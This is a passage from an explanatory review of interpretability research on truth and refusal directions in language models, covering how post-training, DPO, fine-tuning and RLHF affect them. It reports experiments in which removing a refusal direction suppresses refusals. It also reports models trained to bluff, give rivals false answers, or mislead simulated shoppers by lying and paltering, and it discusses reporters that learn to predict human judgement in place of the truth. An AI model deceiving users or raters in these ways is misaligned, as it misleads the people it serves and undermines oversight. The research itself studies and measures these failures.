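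The base model's truth direction steered the instruct model about as well as the instruct model's own. The team added or subtracted a truth direction as Marks and Tegmark had, but measured the effect as the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) divided by the largest change possible before it reached its limit of 1 or −1. If the difference for false statements goes from −0.8 to +0.8, it has moved 1.6 out of a possible 1.8, an effect of 0.89. On statements about cities, the effect was 0.88 with the instruct model's direction and 0.90 with the base model's. The two effects differed by at most 0.04 on every set, for both Llama and Mistral. The instruct model therefore still uses a direction that came from pretraining, at least when it labels statements.

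This comparison can't isolate RLHF, because Llama's instruct model also went through SFT. That matters less because the comparison found no change, so neither stage can have turned the direction very far unless their effects cancelled out. A more serious limit is that both models are small and the statements are short and uncontroversial. None of the statements resembles the question about the mirror, which has a popular but false answer.

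### Refusal as a contrast

The result for truth would be less interesting if every direction survived post-training, so Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusal, which assistants learn as a response to harmful requests. They took the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, then tested the effect of removing that direction from a model's activations. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each version of Llama refused.

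| Direction removed | Base model | SFT version | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| The model's own | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| The SFT version's | not tested | (own) | 36% |
| The base model's | (own) | 99% | 95% |

The instruct model's refusals depended almost entirely on its own refusal direction and hardly at all on the base model's. Adding its own direction made the instruct model refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The base direction had low cosine similarity with the other two, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

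The first column suggests a different reading, that the team may not have found whatever produced the base model's refusals. Removing the base model's direction barely reduced refusals even in the base model. If a model seldom refuses, a contrast between harmful and harmless requests might mostly reflect the topic of the request. The SFT version is also hard to explain simply, because removing its own direction left most refusals in place, yet adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

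Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, argued that refusal begins before chat training. The base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions, and both refused only 3% of harmless ones. In two of the model families, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, a refusal direction from the chat model could induce or suppress refusal in the base model. They concluded that chat training in these families strengthens a mechanism the base model already has.

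The two sets of results are compatible, since Du and colleagues also accept that the refusal direction transfers from a tuned model back to its base. Perhaps the base model contains part of the refusal mechanism but uses it too rarely for researchers to find it. Truth is easier to locate in a base model because every factual statement provides an example.

However, some recent base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies, which now appear on many web pages. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, did not follow the pattern of Qwen and Gemma. One author agreed in the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too* that little is known about the pretraining data of those two families. The author had also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, an older text collection. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the user's and assistant's turns,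 and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful, polite assistant, though its refusals were often incompetent. Here too, the prompt can evidently account for most of the difference between a base model and an assistant.

Refusal may also depend on the kind of post-training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares SFT, SFT with written reasoning and a preference method called ORPO, each applied to the same three base models. The two kinds of SFT used matched data, but ORPO used a different dataset because it needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites this work as showing that some methods produce a distinct refusal mechanism. A finding about one assistant's refusals may therefore not hold for another assistant built from the same base model.

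### Preference training on its own

A study of toxic language comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to the base model GPT-2 medium without an SFT stage first. Like RLHF, DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but it needs no separate reward model.

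The method follows from the formula for the best policy given earlier. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. The difference between the rewards of a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ is then

d = β · log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β · log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)]

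As in InstructGPT's reward model, d is the log odds that a person prefers the first response. DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, by raising the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

Lee and colleagues first looked for the source of toxic language in the base model. Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 units, and each unit adds a fixed vector to the activation when the activation matches that unit's trigger. They used a linear probe for toxicity to find units whose vectors made abusive words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305.

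DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the model, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic units less. When the researchers made a few of these units easier to trigger, toxicity returned to its original level, so the training had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

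Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the changes small. Training also used only about 6,000 pairs, so longer or more varied training might produce larger changes.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes part of this account. Giving the toxic units in several pretrained models the activity they had after DPO reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must involve other units. This doesn't affect the more important finding that the toxic vectors were still in the model after training. Toxicity is also only an analogy for truth, because a model can avoid rude words without changing what it represents about any fact.

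### Turning without losing information

A probe trained on the base model may still work after post-training rotates the truth direction. If the direction rotates by an angle θ, the probe detects a fraction cos θ of the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. A rotation of 35° leaves 82% of that distance, which is plenty if the two groups were well separated before post-training.

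Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to each model's instruct version and to a version fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek R1. The direction for harmful requests turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so part of what survived post-training was sensitivity to alarming topics.

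Tsatsos had also hoped to test models trained only by reinforcement learning, but the available ones had barely changed from their base models. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so testing them could not show whether a probe still works after a large change.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger change after reinforcement learning. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. The direction studied separates mathematics problems from factual questions, so it isn't a truth direction. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.45 across the layers, an angle of about 63°. A new probe fitted to the trained model still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

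That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.99. The score also comes from refitted probes, so it doesn't show whether the original probe would still have worked. Nabi hadn't trained the second model, so some of the change in direction may come from other differences between the models. The study still supports a general warning that a direction found before training may need refitting afterwards, even if the information is still there.

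*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which training damaged a model's behaviour but apparently not the information behind it. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B could answer "I don't know". After the researchers fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step trivia questions, it often gave made-up answers to unanswerable questions.

Linear probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and probes fitted before the fine-tuning worked on the fine-tuned model without adjustment. Only 60 further training steps on suitable examples restored much of the lost honesty. This rapid recovery suggests that the model had not lost the distinction. The probes alone would be weaker evidence, because the unanswerable questions in this test contain false assumptions, which a probe might recognise from their wording. *Honesty Is a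 Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports a similar result for truth: a probe from before reinforcement learning still worked after the model had learned to bluff.

### Training that moves statements across the boundary

All the results so far concern whether a direction survives. A direction can still separate most true statements from false ones even if training moves a few to the other side. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Believe It or Not* by teaching models false facts.

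For each false fact, a language model wrote documents set in a world where the fact was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The instruct version of Llama 3.3 70B was then fine-tuned on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The objective was next-token prediction, so the procedure was more like pretraining than RLHF. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned models generally used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and defended it in arguments with another model.

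The team fitted ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes now classified the false version as true and the original version as false. The exceptions were mainly falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

This doesn't prove that the model had fully adopted the new facts. A persuasive system prompt also reversed the probes' classifications without any training, but the model tended to abandon those claims when challenged. An ordinary truth probe can therefore respond to what the model is currently treating as true, as the experiments with conversations and role-play also suggested.

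Slocum and colleagues then used a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the test. They fitted a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, including other implanted falsehoods, and tested it on the last. This *adversarial probe* had a good chance of finding any single direction that still distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths.

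The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The later events are a weak test of overwriting, because the model had no contrary information to overwrite. The three missed falsehoods about earlier events are therefore the strongest evidence that training can replace one representation with another. The model may not reject even the falsehoods that the probe caught. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

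Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* whether training a model to play someone has a similar effect. They used 15 historical characters and statements that each would have believed but that are now considered false. One of Darwin's was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, then measured how much training raised the scores of the false beliefs.

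The comparison covered three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B, all starting from the instruct model. The lightest was SFT on 300 questions answered in character. *Character training* used DPO to favour responses that fitted a written description of the character, then fine-tuned the model on the character's reflections about itself. The third, included for comparison, fine-tuned the model on harmful medical advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For that model, the false statements denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible.

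| Training | Similarity of truth direction to the original | Movement towards true | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT in character | 0.82 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Character training | 0.40 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 0.28 | 56% |

SFT made the model imitate Darwin convincingly but hardly changed whether probes of its activations classified Darwin's mistakes as true or false. Character training rotated the truth direction most, while emergent misalignment moved the representations of false statements most, so the amount of rotation is a poor guide to how much has changed in what a model represents as true. Because the direction could rotate, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model before measuring how far the statements had moved. The similarities between the truth directions before and after training are approximate, and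 another comparison in the same paper gives 0.97 for SFT.

After SFT, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before it, already well above ordinary falsehoods. Educated people once held these beliefs, so the probe may partly reflect how plausible a statement sounds, which would make it a weaker measure of movement. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and found only a modest correlation (0.21) between a statement's score and whether the model defended it.

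Character training is the closest of these methods to RLHF because it includes preference training on the model's responses. Its results suggest that preferences can shift what a model represents as true when they consistently favour one view of the world. The preferences used to train an ordinary assistant are much more mixed, and most don't concern disputed facts. None of these studies followed the same statements through the base, SFT and RLHF stages of a single model, which researchers would have to do to see how RLHF itself affects the representation of a superstition like the one about mirrors.

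## Whether a model can ignore what it represents

A network's output doesn't have to depend on everything in its activations, so a base model could write "seven years of bad luck" even if its activations distinguish that from "the glass breaks". A network of a few units is enough to prove this. Showing that a language model ignores some information is much harder, because information it uses can look unused if the experiment disturbs the wrong part of the network.

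### A correct sum with no effect

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network that adds three whole numbers, i, j and k. Three units in its middle layer hold the values

i + j,  i + j + k,  k

The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, which could mislead someone into thinking that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

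Swapping activations between runs tests this guess. When the inputs are 4, 5 and 6, the first unit holds 9. The test copies that 9 into the first unit while the network processes 1, 2 and 3. If the network built its total from the first and third units, the output would change to 9 + 3 = 12. It stays at 6, so the first unit has no effect on the output, even though its content is correct.

The same can happen with a truth direction. If a word's output weights are w, a final activation h gives it the score w · h, and adding α times a truth direction t changes this to

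w · (h + αt) = w · h + α(w · t)

If the output weights for every word are orthogonal to the truth direction (w · t = 0), the scores stay the same for any α. For example, if the truth direction is (2, 0) and a word's weights are (0, 5), the activations (0, 1) and (2, 1) both give the word a score of 5, though a probe would classify the first as false and the second as true. If the direction is in an earlier layer, the scores stay the same only if no later layer reads it either.

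Real transformers satisfy this condition only approximately. Because of layer normalisation, adding a long vector in any direction makes the output less confident. Researchers therefore compare the effect of a truth direction with that of random directions rather than with zero.

Models carry information that they don't need for the answer at hand. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures of simple objects to three models that process images and text, and asked one-word questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the activations could read nearly everything about the scene, including the colours and number of objects that the question didn't mention. This makes sense for a general-purpose model, which may have to answer a different question next. Some of the extra information also reached the raw scores of words other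 than "yes" and "no", so it affected the output, but not in a way that would change the answer.

A probe can even find a property that was useless throughout training. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews an experiment that trained models on data where every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

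### Removing a property

Marks and Tegmark swapped activations and added a direction. Another method is to remove information about a property and see what the model does without it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations.

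Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second check, they gave the deleted property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the last step. If performance recovered, the damage had probably come from losing that property.

Their model was BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words. In the experiment below, the words were visible and BERT only had to reproduce them from its last layer's activations. It did this with 94% accuracy before any deletion.

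| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT depended heavily on part-of-speech information. A probe could also find the starts of phrases fairly well, but deleting that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

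The last row is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had to delete 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions to remove grammatical relations, and deleting the same number at random was nearly as harmful.

The result for phrases also applies only to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The same information can also be useless for one task and slightly useful for another. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its original training, deleting information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

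### When a model holds two copies

It is easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model ignores something it uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains this with an activation that stores the same value y twice, h = (y, y). Suppose a probe reads the first copy and the experimenter deletes that copy, leaving (0, y). If the model reads the second copy, its output doesn't change, so y looks unused. If the model reads the first, its output collapses even though y is still available.

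Even the adding network has this problem. Someone who deletes the unit holding i + j can still recover the sum by subtracting the third unit from the second. The output always depends on i and j, but not through the unit the probe found.

Jiang tested this on small models that tracked simple quantities, such as how many brackets were open at each point in a string. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 cases, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's, so the deletion had removed hardly any information.

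Repeating the deletion until no linear probe worked reversed some of the conclusions. Mamba, a pretrained model fine-tuned to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang deleted one direction, but almost all of it after the full deletion. The first effect was also small because the model's activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Even full deletion removes only information that a linear probe can read.

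Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found that in versions of BERT, either half of an activation contained nearly as much information about a sentence's grammatical structure as the whole did. Because the information was duplicated, they trained *dropout probes*, which receive a different random part of the activation at each training step and so have to learn to use every copy.

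They tested ordinary probes and dropout probes on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, using ambiguous sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" If the model uses grammatical structure, changing its activations to fit the other reading should change its answer. Earlier work had found no sign that this model used such structure. Changes made with ordinary probes had small or erratic effects, while those made with dropout probes had larger and more consistent effects.

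However, even the dropout probes never changed the answer's probability by more than 1% in two versions of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A separate measurement found as much structural information in a model of this kind as in the question-answering one, so these models may really ignore structure that they represent. But both versions classified the second sentence as following from the first in every test prompt, and a strong bias toward that answer could have hidden a weak influence.

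A change can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's direction at one layer had the intended effect there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the output stayed the same. Adding the direction at a range of layers did change the output. The puzzle-solving models in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) had many readable features that could be deleted with about as little effect as random deletions. Replacing a model's whole state had much larger effects, so the model must have relied on something in that state outside the deleted directions.

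*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) addresses truth more directly, using a model that had learned from training rewards to give a rival false answers. A linear probe separated true from false perfectly, but adding small amounts of the probe's direction produced no true answers in 1,000 attempts. The unaltered model had never given the rival a true answer either, and counting only changed answers would miss a shift too small to change one.

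Some parts of a truth direction may affect a model's answer more than others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model told to answer deceptively. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks each activation into a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to.

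Deleting these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many the team deleted. Deleting features that only the probe favoured changed about 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. Part of this difference arises because the team chose the shared features for their apparent influence on the answer. The difference was also smaller in repeated runs, where deleting shared features changed 10.5% of answers and deleting probe-only features changed 5.9%. The deletions did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not that was correct.

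### Right information and wrong answers

The best-known claim that a language model can have the right answer and give a wrong one comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They tested LLaMA-7B, a base model, on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Their best probe, on the output of a single attention head, was 83.3% accurate at judging whether a given answer was true. The model wrote true answers to only 31.6% of the questions. Li and colleagues reported a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and generation accuracy.

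The model's task is harder than the probe's. The probe judges one answer at a time and would be right half the time by guessing, while the model has to produce a true answer. If a question had one true answer and four false ones, a probe that was 83.3% accurate on each, with independent errors, would judge all five correctly only about 40% of the time (0.833⁵). The probe also reads the activation at the end of a completed answer, when, as Azaria and Mitchell pointed out, the model can no longer change the answer. Some of the gap may therefore exist because recognising a true answer is easier than writing one, and not because the model ignored anything while writing.

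Li and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering. They chose the 48 attention heads whose probes were most accurate. At every token the model wrote, they shifted each head's output in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones, by 15 times the standard deviation of activations along that direction. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by always declining to comment.

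| Model and method | True × informative |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 43.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers in the prompt | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, both | 51.4% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions) | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, steered | 65.1% |

Random directions hardly helped, even with a stronger shift, so the gain depended on the specific direction and not merely on disturbing the model. But in LLaMA-7B, putting example answers in the prompt worked better than steering. Steering also made the models decline to answer more often. In Vicuna, another fine-tuned model, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%.

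Steering worked, which counts against the idea that the model was ignoring this information. In the adding network, no change to the first unit could affect the output, whereas here moving activations along the truth direction changed what the model wrote, so later layers must respond to that direction. A better description is that the information had some influence, but stronger influences favoured the false answer. Even this is uncertain, because a shift of 15 standard deviations takes activations far outside their normal range, where they may have effects they don't ordinarily have.

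Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, gave the model and the probe a more similar task. They sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one that a probe scored as most likely to be correct. The probe read the activations at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. This is a stricter test than predicting errors in general. A probe can predict many errors just by detecting that a question is hard, but that doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

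Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy on trivia, mathematics and a test of gender bias. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the gain was 30 to 40 points on some types of question, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. Choosing the most common answer always fails on those questions, so the baseline was very low. The probe made little difference on trivia questions that the model usually got right.

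When a probe can tell whether a model's answer is correct, the model may have made that judgement and failed to use it, or the probe may be making the judgement itself. Orgad and colleagues trained their probes on labelled answers from the same task. On a different kind of task, the probes seldom did better than a simple measure of the model's confidence based on token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate representations of truth for different skills. But a probe may also have learned which features go with correct answers in one dataset, and combined them in a way that the model never does. The researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed, so their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

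*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) put the right answer in the prompt, so the test did not depend on world knowledge. A typical prompt set KEY1 to "apple", continued with hundreds of filler tokens, set KEY2 to "banana", and ended with a question about the value of KEY1. The filler repeated a competing word 12 times. A harder version changed the value of one key several times, and the model had to give the first value. There were about 50 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

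In a February 2026 paper, researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B to predict the right word, then tested it on trials where the model had chosen one of the other possible answers. The paper's headline figure, 73.9%, comes from the easiest of four conditions.

| Task | Filler tokens after each value | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
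| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One key, several values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key, several values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The probe probably didn't work out the answer itself, because its only input was the final activation, not the prompt, and the model computes its own word scores from that layer by a similar linear step. The probe is in effect a replacement for the model's output weights, like the new output layer that Chen and colleagues fitted to Llama 2. So on most of the errors in the first row, the right word could be read from the final activation, but the model's output weights ranked another word higher.

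The right word may still have had some influence. In a matching run with 20.3% accuracy, the best wrong word's raw score was about 1.0 higher than the right word's on average, which corresponds to being 2.8 times as probable. That seems like a small gap. With 512 filler tokens, the gap was 5.75, or about 310 times as probable, but the probe also recovered far fewer answers, so the information in the model's last layer faded as its answers got worse.

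Swapping activations suggests where the competition takes place. Karim and colleagues copied activations from runs with harmless filler into runs where the competing word had misled the model. Copying the outputs of some late attention layers moved the answer back towards the right word, while copying those of the last feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, moved it away. They also repeated the right value every 128 tokens, which raised accuracy on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400, even with 1,024 filler tokens. But repetition supplies the information again close to the question, so this result doesn't show that the model had kept it.

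### Judging a statement and continuing a story

A base model must sometimes predict false statements to predict text well. If a superstitious grandmother is talking about a broken mirror, "seven years of bad luck" is a better prediction than the truth, and a model that always gave the true answer would have a higher loss. Training on such text should teach a model to base its predictions on what is true in some contexts and on what the speaker believes in others.

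A made-up formula shows how this could work. Let t be +1 if the model represents "the glass breaks" as true, and let b be −1 if the speaker believes in the bad luck. Let g be 1 when the text calls for a factual judgement and 0 when it continues the speaker's words. Suppose the log odds of the model writing "the glass breaks" rather than "seven years of bad luck" are

d = 3 · g · t + 3 · (1 − g) · b

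When the model answers a factual question, d is 3 and it has a 95% chance of writing that the glass breaks. In the grandmother's speech, d is −3 and the chance is 5%. A probe could read t perfectly in both contexts. Reversing t would lower the first probability from 95% to 5% and leave the second unchanged, which would show that the model uses the truth feature when it answers the question but ignores it in the speech.

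Most of the evidence that truth directions affect output comes from tasks that call for true answers. Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label statements as true or false, and Du and colleagues used such labels to show that a base model's direction still steers its instruct version. Li and colleagues let their models write freely, but only in answer to questions. None of these experiments shows how much the same direction would affect output when a model writes a novel or imitates a flat-earther. Researchers could test this by adding the direction at the same strength in both kinds of text.

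Some evidence suggests that models work roughly like the formula. The small arithmetic model of Joshi and colleagues apparently computed both the true and the false answer, then gave whichever fitted the speaker. Tucker and colleagues tested two kinds of BERT fine-tuned from the same base model. Both still contained information about grammatical structure, but only one showed signs of using it. Later training can therefore probably change when a model uses information without changing the information itself. Post-training could turn the base model's answer about the mirror into the assistant's in this way.

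A model that makes a false statement in a story, however, isn't always ignoring a truth feature. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying to a Gemma model a role-play in which the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. For questions related to the conversation, the activations reversed, so that factual answers fell on the non-factual side of the direction. For general questions, they stayed roughly where they had been. When the activations reverse, a false answer would agree with the feature that the probe reads, and the model would be ignoring the truth only if some other part of it still represented the truth.

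### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may represent something that people can't check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, named the problem of what developers should do in this case *eliciting latent knowledge*. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. To predict this well, it has to represent what is happening in the room. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks fine, but the system's internal state may reflect the theft.

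People could train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions about the vault from that internal state, using examples where they were confident of the answers. The reporter could learn to translate what the system represents about the diamond, as intended, or to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. Both methods give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so people couldn't tell from the training data which one the reporter had learned.

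Mistakes in the training labels make an honest reporter even harder to get. Suppose people label 1,000 situations, and in ten of them they call the diamond safe when a thief has taken it. A reporter that tells the truth agrees with 990 labels, while one that predicts people's judgements agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the second. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered ways to favour honest reporting, but found cases in which each could fail. For example, penalising complicated reporters could fail because predicting a person's conclusion might be simpler than translating the system's representation of the world.

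RLHF has the same structure, because its reward comes from what people think of a response. Li and colleagues similarly say that training a model to please an annotator could make some form of deception the best strategy. This could happen even if the model represents the truth. Farquhar and colleagues found signs that a base model's activations can carry a character's stated opinion as well as the correct answer, so a model might represent both what is true and what its raters will believe. Where these differ, the reward favours what the raters will believe. They seldom differ on whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck, since most raters know this is a superstition, so RLHF should favour the true answer there. The risk is in questions that raters get wrong, and experiments are needed to find out whether actual training rewards produce false claims on them.

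Probes don't avoid the problem, because people have to label the statements used to train them. Contrast-consistent search was designed to work without labels, but nothing in the method favours truth over other consistent properties. Swapping activations could help in principle. An experimenter could change what the model represents about the footage, leave its representation of the diamond alone, and see whether the answer changes. But the experimenter would first have to find both representations and tell them apart in cases where people can't tell what happened to the diamond.

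## What happens when training rewards something other than the truth

RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, even when the raters can't check them, as when a customer asks a shop's assistant about a television. In several experiments that rewarded false or unsupported answers more than honest ones, models often learned to give the false or unsupported answers. In one set of experiments, a probe showed that the models still distinguished the true cases from the false ones.

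### A shop assistant trained to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant in a simulated online shop. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar's claims still depend on the truth, which the liar reverses.

In each scenario, the customer sees the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant sees the products' specifications. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product's specifications listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or omitted it. The customer would be happiest if the cheapest product had the feature, so saying that it does could earn the assistant a better rating.

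The assistants came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. The researchers called their method RLHF, but Llama 3.1 70B played both the customer and the rater, so the feedback came from a model imitating people. The model rated each conversation at its end, before the customer could find out whether the product was suitable. The table shows how often each assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

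| Specifications | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Claims in the last row contradict information in the assistant's prompt, so they are hard to attribute to ignorance. In the middle row, the assistant has no information and should say so.

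The assistants also became more misleading without saying anything false. One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended one for $302. Afterwards, it recommended one for $268 as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", although the specifications didn't give its filter type. Liang and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. They measured the harm on a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Paltering lowered the customer's score by about 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after. But paltering is hard to identify reliably. The researchers used a language model to label it, and people who tried to label similar replies agreed with one another only slightly.

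To measure indifference to truth, they compared what the assistant told customers with what it appeared to believe. They asked the model whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and took the probability of the "yes" option as its belief. Their *Bullshit Index* is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief for features the assistant claims are present, μ₀ is the average belief for features it claims are absent, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of features it claims are present. The result, r, is the correlation between beliefs and claims.

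Suppose the beliefs for four features are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If the assistant claims only the first two, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it claims only the features with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the average belief is the same for claimed and unclaimed features, and the index is 1. A consistent liar would claim only the last two, which gives an r of −0.95 and an index of 0.05. A low index therefore means that claims depend on beliefs, but not that they are honest.

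RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Positive claims increased most where the belief was low, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. This is plausible, but they measured belief with a token probability instead of probing the activations. That probability comes from the same output layer as the assistant's claims, and RLHF can change it too. The question also had no "not specified" option. The researchers acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

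Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had already tested whether the timing of the ratings caused the problem. A rating at the end of a conversation depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Their alternative method shows the rater a simulated outcome first, such as whether the television really has the right screen. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the customer's actual benefit below zero, while training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both.

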